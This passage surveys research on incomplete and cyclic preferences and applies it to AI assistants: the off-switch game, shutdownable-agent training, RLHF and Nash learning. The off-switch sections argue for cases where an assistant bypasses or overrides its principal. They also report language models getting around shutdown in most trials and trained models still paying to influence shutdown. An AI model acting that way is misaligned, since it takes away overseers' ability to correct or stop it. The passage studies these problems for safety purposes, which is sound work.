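A simpler approach is to let people say that they have no preference, and give them a reason to be honest about it. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people online to compare gambles that paid different sums depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For each pair, a participant could rank one gamble higher, rank the two equally, or say that she did not know how she ranked them. An algorithm used her rankings to choose between two other gambles for her and ignored the pairs she had not ranked, so she had a reason to say when she had no view.

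Thirty-nine per cent of participants said at least once that they did not know. They gave this answer in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons, and even the most undecided participant gave it in just 17 out of 50.

The participants seemed to distinguish not knowing from indifference. When a question compared a gamble with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two options equally and less than 1 per cent said they did not know. They tended to report ties between gambles with similar payoffs, and to say they did not know when the payoffs were further apart. A separate group of 200 people faced some questions that hid part of the payoffs or described them with complicated formulas, and 76 per cent of this group said at least once that they did not know.

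These answers could still describe an unknown preference. Of the participants who used the option, 75 per cent said they did so because they didn't know which gamble they preferred, and only 17 per cent said it was because they didn't know how to compare the gambles. The first answer fits someone who thinks she has a preference but can't identify it. Halevy and colleagues also point out that the algorithm could not detect a preference for a random mixture of two gambles over either one alone, so participants with that preference could not report it accurately.

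Nielsen and Rigotti also asked participants to choose between the same gambles without the option of saying that they did not know. Participants chose the gamble they had ranked lower 14 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of them did this at least once. If every such reversal reveals a gap, 98 per cent of participants had one. Nielsen and Rigotti support this reading by pointing out that reversals were most common for the pairs that other participants most often declined to rank, with correlations of about 0.8. But people also make more mistakes when a comparison is difficult, so complete preferences with random errors could produce the same correlations.

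It is also unclear whether the gaps come from tastes or beliefs. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probabilities, 37 per cent still said at least once that they did not know, almost the same share as before. They conclude that people are mainly unsure how much risk they want to take. By contrast, when Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure sum, the repeated ticks almost disappeared. Their participants' comparisons were easier, with a single prize on one side and a fixed payment on the other, so the results may not conflict, but they suggest that the source of a gap can differ from one task to another.

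### Gaps without risk

Choices between gift cards don't involve probabilities. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) reports choices by 273 people from 50 menus made up of pairs of £10 gift cards. They could select as many options from a menu as they liked, and some could also avoid choosing at a small cost.

If people can select more than one option, experimenters can run a version of the small-improvement test. Suppose someone selects both options from a menu of x and y, so she seems to prefer neither. She selects only z from a menu of x and z, but both options from a menu of y and z. If her preferences are transitive and she selects every option to which she prefers no other, she has a gap between x and y. Option z serves the same purpose as the extra dollar, although it need not be a small improvement.

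Gerasimou compared each person's choices with those predicted by utility maximisation and by two models in which people have gaps in their preferences. Utility maximisation was the best match for 34 per cent of participants, and the models with gaps for 22 per cent. None of the models came within 10 per cent of a perfect fit for the rest. Many people therefore departed from utility maximisation, but most of them did not clearly follow a model with gaps either.

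A related experiment on deferral gives more support to partial preferences among people who hesitate. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that most participants who put off choices departed from utility maximisation mainly by hesitating, not by choosing inconsistently. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted most of them better than utility maximisation did.

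Hare's coin toss and Lederman's trades require a gap between *outcomes* and uncertainty about which outcome one will get. In the experiments with urns, shapes and words, the outcomes were sums of money, and people presumably preferred more to less, so any gaps were between gambles or lotteries. There could be gaps between the gift cards, but choosing among them involved no risk. These experiments therefore do not show whether people with gaps would take Hare's sweetened gamble, or whether they obey Negative Dominance.

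### Apparent cycles

A person with transitive preferences can still make choices that form a cycle if she must choose each time. For example, the woman with the vouchers may choose the beach over skiing with the extra $20, skiing without the money over the beach, and skiing with the $20 over skiing without it.

Nielsen and Rigotti found some evidence that gaps in preferences contribute to intransitive choices. Transitivity failed in 4.0 per cent of participants' forced choices, but in only 1.7 per cent of their strict preferences when they could also report a tie or say that they did not know. Of the failures in forced choices, 29 per cent involved a pair that the participant had elsewhere declined to rank or called a tie. But 22 per cent of the transitive choices also involved such a pair, so most of the failures need another explanation.

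The best-known evidence for real cycles comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered students five lotteries, from a 7 in 24 chance of $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4. Each step lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24. Students who ignored such small differences in probability would choose the larger prize between neighbouring lotteries, but might choose the better chance between the first and last, where the difference was large enough to notice. Several students showed this pattern over many repetitions. Tversky had selected eight students from a group of 18 because a first session suggested that they might choose this way, so his experiment shows that cycles can occur, but not how common they are.

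Even a repeated pattern like this need not come from cyclic preferences, because a person's tastes may vary from day to day while remaining transitive each day. If she is equally likely each day to have any of the three orders that the husband considered for his wife, she will usually choose x over y, y over z, and z over x.

This explanation can't account for every pattern of choices. A transitive order can contain at most two of those three preferences, so if her tastes vary in this way, the three frequencies can't add up to more than 200 per cent. If she made each choice 80 per cent of the time, for example, the total would be 240 per cent, which would rule the explanation out. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober tested conditions of this kind in 2011 and found that most of the data fitted a mixture of transitive orders. But the test can miss real cycles. Someone with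 a stable cycle who makes frequent mistakes might make each choice only 65 per cent of the time, and the total of 195 per cent would pass the test.

David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna have since tested lotteries built on the same principle as the red, blue and green dice. They reported cycles in the direction expected if people prefer whichever lottery is more likely to pay more. That would suggest that some people use such a rule, but people can use a rule without endorsing its results. A normative theory that permits cycles would gain more support if people stood by their choices after someone pointed out the cycle.

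Gaps and cycles may also occur together. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports both in data from a task resembling a choice of investments, in which each security pays in only one state of the world. Most theories allow only one of the two, and the paper calls for a model that allows both, keeps something like Independence, and can be tested against data. Hara, Ok and Riella's theory of coalitions already seems to meet part of this need, since it keeps Independence without requiring completeness or transitivity, but it concerns lotteries with known probabilities.

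## Acting for a principal whose preferences are partly unknown or partly absent

A guardian, a travel agent and a calendar program all act for a *principal*, the person whose preferences are supposed to decide the matter. When she hesitates, she may have a preference she can't identify, or she may have no preference. Those choosing for her, like experimenters, find it hard to tell which is true, and they have to judge whether it is worth asking her and what they could learn from her answer.

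### The off-switch game

Computer scientists study this problem with *assistance games*, in which a person and an assistant share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences. Only the person knows what those preferences are, and the assistant has to learn about them from her behaviour.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. The assistant moves first and can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action to the principal and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the assistant off. Taking the action without asking stands for every way of bypassing her, including disabling the off switch. The action has a utility of U for her, and switching off has a utility of 0. She knows U, but the assistant has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

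Suppose the assistant manages a woman's calendar and can accept an invitation for her to give a talk. The talk is worth either 4 or −2 to her, and the assistant thinks these values are equally likely. If it accepts, she gets (4 − 2)/2 = 1 on average. If it declines, she gets 0. The assistant should ask her, because she will accept if the talk is worth 4 and decline if it is worth −2, which gives her (4 + 0)/2 = 2 on average.

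The advantage of asking over the better of the other two options is

Δ = the smaller of P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0].

The first term is what asking gains over declining, here 2, and the second is what it gains over accepting, here 1. Neither term can be negative, and both are positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. If the assistant's beliefs about U follow a bell curve, Δ grows as the curve gets wider and shrinks as its centre moves away from zero.

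The argument works only if the assistant is uncertain and the principal's answer depends on what the action is worth to her. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever value is true. Asking is then worth 2 − 3e, which is better than accepting as long as e is below one third. But if the assistant is certain that the talk is worth 4, asking is worth 4(1 − e), so accepting without asking is better if there is any chance she will make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car has no uncertainty about what it should do and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big off switch.

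The principal also needs to know enough about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases in which she and the assistant have different information. Suppose the organisers have told the assistant in confidence that they will give the speaker a prize, which makes the talk worth accepting. If the principal would decline based on what she knows, the assistant has a reason to accept without asking, because it cares about her preferences. An assistant may therefore bypass even a rational principal whose goals it shares.

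### When there is nothing to find out

Now suppose the woman knows everything relevant about the talk. It would help her career but cost her a weekend with her family, and she has no exact rate at which she would trade one for the other. The talk is worth 4 on one of her admissible utility functions and −2 on another. If the assistant asks, she has to say something, so she picks at random. The numbers are the same as before, but asking no longer has the same results:

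| | Worth 4 | Worth −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 4 | −2 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, if she knows which value is true | 4 | 0 |
| Ask, if she has a gap | 2 | −1 |

If she knows which value is true, asking is at least as good as accepting or declining in both columns. The assistant can tell this without assigning probabilities to the two values or finding a common scale for them. If her preferences have a gap, the columns represent two admissible functions instead of two possibilities. On the first function, asking is worse than accepting but better than declining. On the second, it is better than accepting but worse than declining. The unanimity rule therefore ranks none of the three options above another, and the case for asking no longer holds.

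Her answer was valuable in the first case because it depended on what the talk was worth to her. When her preferences have a gap, her answer does not depend on anything the assistant was trying to find out. A different habit would not make asking more useful. If she declines whenever she has no preference, as in Bewley's rule of inertia, asking her has the same result as declining on her behalf.

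If an assistant treats a preference its principal lacks as one it merely doesn't know, it will expect too much from asking her and infer too much from her answer. For example, suppose she has no preference about whether to give a talk, but happens to say yes when asked. The assistant may conclude that she likes giving talks and accept the next five invitations for her.

Several things could restore the case for asking. One is that the assistant may not know whether she has a gap. Suppose it thinks there is a one in four chance that she does, and that otherwise the talk is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to her. On the two functions that represent her possible gap, asking scores 2 and 1.25, accepting scores 1.75 and 0.25, and declining scores 0 and 0. Asking is best on both, and remains so until the probability of a gap exceeds one third.

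She may also care about making the decision herself. If that is worth an extra v on both functions, asking scores 2 + v and −1 + v. Asking beats declining on both functions once v reaches 1, and is at least as good as accepting on both once v reaches 2. On this account, whether the assistant should ask depends on how much she minds it deciding for her, and a large enough benefit on one function could keep the two functions from agreeing.

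Many people would say instead that she has a right to decide, which the assistant must respect whatever the expected payoffs. A doctor may not choose for a patient who is torn between two treatments merely because the patient's answer will be arbitrary. This view gives a firmer reason to ask, but it depends on a principle about authority that is not part of the off-switch game.

Another reason is that she remembers what she has already turned down. People with gaps in their preferences can avoid sure losses by taking past refusals into account. If she recently refused a better-paid talk on the same weekend, she may have to decline this one to avoid ending up with something worse than what she refused. An assistant that does not know her history could accept it and complete a money pump on her behalf.

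### Learning from a principal who makes mistakes

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) extend the off-switch game to principals who make mistakes and principals whose preferences are incomplete. They object that in earlier versions, such as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the assistant never learns about the principal's preferences. They also find it unrealistic that, in the 2017 paper, a principal who isn't rational minimises her own utility.

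They use a *signalling game*, in which one player knows something and sends a message to another who doesn't. They first presented this model in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). It has four steps:

1. Chance determines the principal's utility function and the random errors in her choices.
2. She sends the assistant a record of her choices between various options.
3. The assistant updates its beliefs about her utility function. It then carries out a new option x, keeps the status quo o, or defers to her.
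4. If it defers, she chooses between x and o, possibly making another error.

The errors are largest in relative terms when two options are nearly equal in value to her. She almost always chooses correctly when one is much better. Benavoli and colleagues call her *boundedly rational* if she makes such errors, and prove the following results:

| | Assistant certain of her utilities | Assistant uncertain |
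|---|---|---|
| Rational principal | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Boundedly rational principal | Deferring is never optimal | Depends on her errors and its uncertainty |

In 1,000 simulations, Benavoli and colleagues gave assistants 30 noisy choices each and compared four ways of learning from them. An assistant that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. The other three methods also tracked how uncertain the estimate was, and they led the assistant to defer about equally often. The researchers conclude that an assistant should not rely on a model that gives only point predictions.

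If answering has any downside for the principal, an assistant that is certain of her utilities never asks, even when she is rational. She arguably has no reason to send a misleading record, because the assistant is trying to give her what she wants. One exception is a principal who foresees that she will later choose wrongly and wants the assistant to learn the mistaken preference, but this strategy is not expected to help her over repeated games.

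### Forcing an answer

The model so far gives the principal a single utility function. Benavoli and colleagues next consider a rational principal with two, and ask what her choices look like if she has to pick between options she can't rank. They suppose she gives the first function a weight w and the second 1 − w, but can't keep w exactly the same from one choice to the next.

For the talk worth 4 or −2, the weighted value is 4w − 2(1 − w) = 6w − 2, which is positive when w is above one third. If w averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she will accept about 75 per cent of such invitations. An assistant that assumes she has one utility function will value each talk at 0.4, the value at the average weight, and treat about a quarter of her answers as mistakes. If it is certain of this, it will calculate that asking is worth 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 from accepting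 every time, so it will accept without asking.

The apparent errors come mostly from conflicts between the functions. For the talk, the standard deviation of the weighted value is 0.1 × (4 + 2) = 0.6. For an invitation worth 4 on one function and 3 on the other, it would be only 0.1, with an average value of 3.4, so she would accept every time. Her choices are erratic only where her functions disagree. A model with equally large errors for every choice cannot capture this pattern.

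As a remedy, Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the principal say that she can't rank two options and having the assistant learn several utility functions at once. In a demonstration with 100 simulated choices among 60 options, their method recovers two functions that lead to the same choices as the originals. They claim that with such an assistant, deferring to a rational principal is never dominated, meaning that no alternative does better by the standard of unanimity.

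That claim is too strong. Suppose the principal has two admissible utility functions and, relative to the status quo, x is equally likely to be worth 4 on the first and −2 on the second, or the reverse. She doesn't prefer x to the status quo in either case, and Benavoli and colleagues assume that she then keeps the status quo. Deferring therefore scores 0 on both functions. Carrying out x without asking scores (4 − 2)/2 = 1 on both, so it dominates deferring. Their proof applies the argument for a single utility function to each function separately. This assumes she chooses x whenever x is better on that function, which would score 2 on both, but she makes only one choice and can't follow both functions at once.

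This is the lottery over apples and oranges that Lederman used against Independence. An assistant that follows the unanimity rule would override the principal here because acting is better on average by both her standards. One that obeys Negative Dominance would have no preference for acting, since she prefers neither possible result to the status quo. So letting the principal report gaps in her preferences keeps the assistant under her supervision only if the assistant also has a suitable rule for ranking lotteries.

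Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only where one option is strictly better, and say that in other cases the assistant remains undecided and takes no action. This default protects the principal from some unwanted changes. But it needs a justification other than her ranking, because she does not prefer the status quo either.

### Taking a box for someone else

Suppose the assistant has to choose a box for the woman in Hare's example, who has a gap between a skiing holiday and a beach holiday. The larger box also contains $20. The rules give the assistant different instructions:

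| Rule | Larger or smaller box |
|---|---|
| Averaging over candidate utility functions | Larger |
| Unanimity rule and prospectism | Larger |
| Stochastic Dominance, corrected | Larger |
| Statewise Maximality and Competitiveness | Either |
| Negative Dominance | Allows a preference for the larger |

None of these rules forbids taking the larger box, so the assistant can take it without knowing which rule is correct or whether the woman has a preference gap or an unknown preference. Someone choosing for herself could reason the same way, but she doesn't have to justify her choice to anybody. An assistant that leaves $20 of another person's money behind does, and "you won't be able to say that you would have preferred the other prize" is a weak justification.

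The woman may also have preferences between the boxes themselves. If she has thought about Hare's puzzle and wants the larger box, the assistant should respect that preference like any other, even if Competitiveness is true. The assistant then has to learn more than her ranking of outcomes.

The coin toss between Lederman's two trades is a harder case, because the unanimity rule and Negative Dominance conflict there. An assistant makes many choices, which may matter here. A hundred tosses for one person will almost certainly leave her with more of both fruits. But if the assistant accepts one toss for each of a hundred people, each person ends up with a trade they did not prefer to what they had. A company that looks only at the average result across users would miss this difference.

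### Planning with goals that the user has not ranked

An assistant that carries out a long task has to choose a plan rather than a single act. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) gives a method for choosing one when the user has ranked some goals but not others. Each goal describes a course of events, such as delivering a parcel before recharging a battery.

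The method turns the user's goals into an *automaton*, which tracks which goals the events so far have met, and combines it with a *Markov decision process*, which gives the probability that each action will lead from one state to another. It then turns the user's ranking into several numerical objectives for the planner. A plan is *Pareto-optimal* if no other plan does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Rahmani and colleagues prove that these are exactly the plans that no other plan beats under the *weak stochastic ordering*, their way of comparing probability distributions.

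This turns a ranking with gaps into a problem that existing software can handle, but the choice of ordering matters a lot. The weak ordering, as standardly defined, is the usual form of Stochastic Dominance, which failed for the person choosing between cafés. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) adds two other orderings and examines how they affect the choice of plan. The strong ordering is the corrected, upper-set test. The weak\* ordering compares plans' chances of ending up with something no better than each single outcome.

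In the café example, one plan has a 50% chance of giving both good coffee and quiet and a 50% chance of giving neither, while the other always gives exactly one of the two. The weak ordering favours the first plan, and the strong ordering leaves the plans unranked. The weak\* ordering favours the second plan, because only the first can give neither. A planner that used the weak or weak\* ordering would therefore discard one of the plans, although the user's ranking of outcomes gives it no reason to.

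Even with the strong ordering, the planner usually has several unbeaten plans left and has to pick one. A common method is to give each objective a weight and maximise the weighted total. Any positive weights lead to a Pareto-optimal plan, but the user's ranking doesn't determine which weights to use.

### Building one utility function out of fragments

Stuart Armstrong proposed in a 2019 research agenda that an assistant should construct a single utility function for its principal. He uses "partial preferences" to mean comparisons that a person makes within a mental picture that omits most details of the situation, not transitive preferences with gaps. For example, she may imagine missing a friend's wedding and think it would be worse than missing a meeting, without considering what else would be different.

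The assistant would collect many such fragments, which may conflict, and weight them by how strongly she holds them. Her views about her own preferences, such as a wish to care less about status, would also affect the weights. The assistant would then combine the weighted fragments into one function that covers situations she has never imagined.

An assistant with such a function can always choose, but only because the function fills the gaps in the principal's preferences. If it gives equal weight to her career and her family, the talk is worth (4 − 2)/2 = 1, and any weight above one third on her career also makes it worth accepting. Once the function is complete, the assistant has no more reason to ask her. Armstrong wanted the principal's views to guide the weighting as far as possible. But a person with a preferential gap between two careers may have no view about the weights either,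 in which case the choice depends on how the assistant sets them.

### Gaps by design

Elliott Thornley proposes putting gaps in the AI system's preferences instead. He wants a system that pursues its goals competently but neither prevents nor causes a press of its shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the theorem that motivates the proposal. An agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Suppose it assigns a value of 10 to a future in which nobody presses the button and 4 to one in which somebody does. If it leaves the button alone, the two futures are equally likely and the expected value is 7. If it cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent, the expected value rises to 9.4.

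Thornley proves that, given six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the future where the button is unpressed, and will reliably cause the press if it prefers the future where the button is pressed. The assumptions include transitivity, planning by working backward from later choices, and indifference to whether it has tampered with the button, as long as the results are the same. The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between the two futures.

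In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) recommend training agents to have preferences only between *trajectories* of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Such an agent prefers collecting more coins to fewer when both trajectories last ten steps, but has no preference between any ten-step trajectory and any twenty-step one. They argue that this agent plausibly won't spend resources to make one length more likely than another.

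The argument has a gap at the word "plausibly". Suppose an agent could pay one coin to make a long trajectory more likely. Paying has higher expected utility on some admissible utility functions, where long trajectories are much better than short ones, and lower expected utility on others. The unanimity rule therefore permits the agent to pay. To rule this out, the agent has to compare its options separately for each length. At every length, paying leaves it with one coin fewer, so it should not pay.

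Thornley's group trains agents to behave this way with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. The group then measures the agent's *neutrality* and *usefulness*. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each available length. To calculate usefulness, the group divides the number of coins the agent collects in a trajectory by the maximum possible for that length, then averages this fraction over the lengths the agent brings about.

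Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, report the newest tests. In simple grid worlds, agents trained with this reward scored 11 or 18 per cent higher on usefulness than agents trained with a conventional one, depending on the learning algorithm. The group also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then tested them in a new kind of situation, where they could pay to influence when shutdown would occur:

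| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

These figures, from *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, suggest that the training carries over to situations new to the models. But the models still have a probability of between a fifth and a third of giving something up to influence shutdown, which would be far too high for a powerful system.

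Thorstad objects that the gaps make agents less useful in the ordinary sense. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A conventional agent extends the game and collects both coins. A neutral agent extends it only half the time, and would do the same if the longer game offered a thousand coins. Its usefulness score would still be perfect, because the score compares only trajectories of the same length. He likens this to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, which ignores the effect of not paying on whether he goes to jail.

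State-by-state reasoning ordinarily requires that the choice not affect the probabilities of the states, but an agent's choices do affect how long it runs. Thornley's agents are designed to ignore that effect, because an agent that took it into account would have a reason to resist shutdown. Whether the resulting loss of usefulness is acceptable depends on how often useful tasks require an agent to keep itself running, and on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training.

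Thorstad thinks the second danger is easy to overstate. A request to shut down is evidence that something has gone wrong, as in the off-switch game, so an agent that cares about people's preferences may want to comply. He also discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen language models that continuing with a task would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models, all released in 2025, got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow it cut this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When researchers at DeepMind explained to three models how to shut themselves down, the models stopped resisting. Thorstad concludes that clear instructions solve much of the problem, though he grants that this was one task with nothing serious at stake.

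### Putting the command first

Benavoli and colleagues keep the agent's preferences between running and shutting down complete, but make them depend on the principal's command. They assume that the value of obeying the command is independent of the value of the task, so the two are added. They prove that, under this assumption, no fixed value for shutting down can make the agent obey both a command to continue and a command to shut down. If shutting down always earns a bonus large enough to outweigh any task, the agent will shut down even when its principal wants it to continue, so the bonus has to go to whichever option she asked for.

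An assistant would struggle to learn such values from examples. If the examples don't record which command the principal gave, the assistant will learn to favour whichever option she chose more often. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building in the bonus and learning only the values of tasks.

A finite bonus for obeying may be too small. If obeying is worth 100 and each task is worth up to 30, the agent will obey when one task is at stake but may disobey when four are. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but every option that earned it would have the same infinite total, so the agent couldn't tell a good task from a bad one. Their solution is a *lexicographic* ranking, like the order of words in a dictionary. The agent first compares options by whether they obey the command and considers the tasks only to break ties. This ranking violates continuity, the axiom that also excluded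 someone who would pay 1,000 dollars for any increase in her chance of survival.

Strict priorities are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that an assistant that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown command is clear enough to avoid most of this problem, provided someone has arranged a safe way to stop, such as a pilot who can take over from an autopilot. They have not yet worked out how to implement the ranking in a real system.

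Their model also takes the command as given and does not cover what an agent might do before receiving it. Obeying either command earns the same score at the top level, so an agent that could influence which command it receives would compare the two futures by the tasks it could finish in each. If it could finish more by continuing to run, it would have a reason to discourage its principal from asking it to stop. Thornley's agents would not have that reason, because they have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one.

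## Learning from comparisons that do not form an order

The calendar assistant had a single principal, but companies that train language models collect judgements from many people, usually by showing an annotator two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They then have to turn many such comparisons into one way of behaving, although the comparisons may form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

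### One score per answer

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Engineers first use the annotators' judgements to fit a *reward model*, which scores each answer. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

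The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores of two answers into the probability that an annotator prefers x to y:

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded judgements most likely.

Like any assignment of one number to each option, these scores can't represent a cycle. If x usually beats y and y usually beats z, x must have a higher score than z and usually beat it. The formula also determines how often x beats z. If x beats y and y beats z, each two times out of three, the odds of 2 to 1 multiply to 4 to 1, so x must beat z 80 per cent of the time.

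If a model gives each answer one score and predicts that the higher-scored answer usually wins, it can't represent a cycle of majority preferences, whatever formula it uses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without ties, scores can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

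Suppose equal numbers of annotators hold each of the three orders that the husband considered for his wife. Then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each in two thirds of judgements. Halpern and colleagues show that, at the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. If engineers compare every pair equally often, each answer wins two thirds of the time against one rival and one third against the other, so its average is one half. The best fit therefore gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair, as it would if every annotator had tossed a coin.

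Because the three answers have equal scores, the second stage should in theory leave their relative probabilities as they were in the starting model. In practice, chance makes the fitted scores slightly unequal, and training can magnify the difference. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* reports a test with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, and 2,048 simulated judgements about favourite colours that contained this cycle. After RLHF, the model gave the same arbitrary colour every time, green in the reported run.

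### What average win rates leave out

Ranking answers by their average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count, and it can mislead even when there is no cycle. In another example from *Jackpot!*, two people out of five prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue beats each of the other colours three votes to two, but red wins seven of its ten comparisons and blue only six, so red gets the highest score. If nobody had asked about green, blue would have won. The experiments confirmed both results for RLHF.

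The scores also depend on how often each answer appears in the comparisons. Suppose the language model tends to produce z in two nearly identical wordings, so that half the candidate answers are z and a quarter each are x and y. If a comparison between two copies of the same answer counts as a tie, the average win rates become 46 per cent for x, 54 per cent for y and 50 per cent for z. The reward model then ranks y first, because y beats the answer with the extra copy, and x last, although two thirds of annotators still prefer x to y. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but engineers must decide in advance which answers count as close.

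### A policy that no other policy beats

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It can therefore represent any pattern of majority preferences, including a cycle.

Training then becomes a game between two *policies*, where a policy is a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Each policy produces an answer, and its payoff is the probability that a person prefers that answer to the other one. The aim is to choose the policy π that maximises

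the lowest value of P(π beats π′), over all rival policies π′.

In the cycle, a policy that always gives x wins only a third of the time against one that always gives z. A policy that picks evenly at random among the three answers wins half the time against any other policy.

The even mixture is an unbeaten lottery, and the minimax argument that guarantees one for Fishburn's agent also applies here. *Jackpot!* proves that the target of Nash learning is the maximal lottery of the annotators' preferences, if annotators who are indifferent between two answers pick one at random. In the colour test, a policy trained through self-play gave each colour about a third of the time. In the example with five people, it chose blue whether or not green was available.

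Finding this policy takes some care. If a policy simply trains against its latest version, too much x leads to more z, which leads to more y, and the policy may circle around the solution without settling. Munos and colleagues address this with an algorithm called *Nash-MD*, in which the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model. One update has three steps:

1. Form the blend by taking a weighted geometric average of the two policies' probabilities.
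2. Calculate each answer's chance of beating an answer drawn from the blend.
3. Multiply each answer's probability in the blend by e^(η × that chance), where η is the step size, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the current policy gives x too often, the starting model gives all three answers equally often, the blend weights the two policies equally, and η is 1:

| | x | y | z |
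|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Blend with the starting model | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Chance of beating the blend | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| New policy | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The blend moves the policy towards the starting model, and z gains more than y because z beats the answer that the policy gives too often. Munos and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the policy converges to the solution of a version of the game that penalises distance from the starting model. The algorithm does not have to store earlier policies, which would take a lot of memory for a language model.

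They tested the method on summarising text, using a large language model, PaLM 2, to judge which summaries were better:

| Training method | Preferred to the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| Nash-MD, 12.5% weight on the starting model | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, 37.5% weight | 56.1% |
| Self-play, with no weight on the starting model | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, 75% weight | 28.4% |
| Training against the starting model alone | 14.8% |

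Munos and colleagues say that these figures do not establish that Nash learning is superior, because the two approaches learned from different models of people's preferences. The figures also do not test how well Nash learning handles cycles, because the judge had a clear favourite, a Nash-MD policy that beat all 13 others. The results do contain a cycle, in which the RLHF model beats self-play, self-play beats Nash-MD with a 50 per cent weight, and that policy beats the RLHF model. But two of the three margins are only 50.1 to 49.9, so the cycle could easily be noise.

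Engineers can also apply the idea without retraining a model. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) describes sampling several answers to a prompt, comparing every pair with a preference model, and solving the resulting game by linear programming or a short run of self-play.

### How much better is an unbeaten policy?

Halpern and colleagues report a theoretical argument by Gölz and colleagues for Nash learning. Gölz and colleagues assume that each answer gives each annotator a reward between 0 and 1, and that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with their rewards multiplied by a number η. Here η measures how reliably annotators pick the answer they like better. The *distortion* of a policy is the highest possible average reward divided by the policy's average reward, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons.

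When η is large, a policy that simply maximises the reward model's score can have a distortion of at least about η. For Nash learning, the distortion is never more than about η/2, and no method that sees one comparison per annotator can guarantee less. The worst case for a reward model is therefore at least about twice as bad. This result assumes that everyone's rewards share a common scale from 0 to 1, which the comparisons do not supply.

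Nash learning does not always preserve minority views, though some hope it will. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the unpenalised solution mixes answers exactly when no single answer beats all the others. So if three groups' preferences form a cycle, each group gets some of what it wants. But if 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer the only alternative, the policy always gives the first. Changing the payoffs can't fully solve this. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that no game of this type with a smooth payoff can make a policy's probabilities match people's preferences exactly.

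### Scores for pairs of answers

A preference model that compares two answers directly has to process every pair separately, so 100 answers require 4,950 comparisons. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a design that takes less computation. It gives each answer a list of numbers and calculates the score for a pair from the two lists. The score for x against y is always the negative of the score for y against x, so it plays the same role as Fishburn's φ. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also makes this connection.

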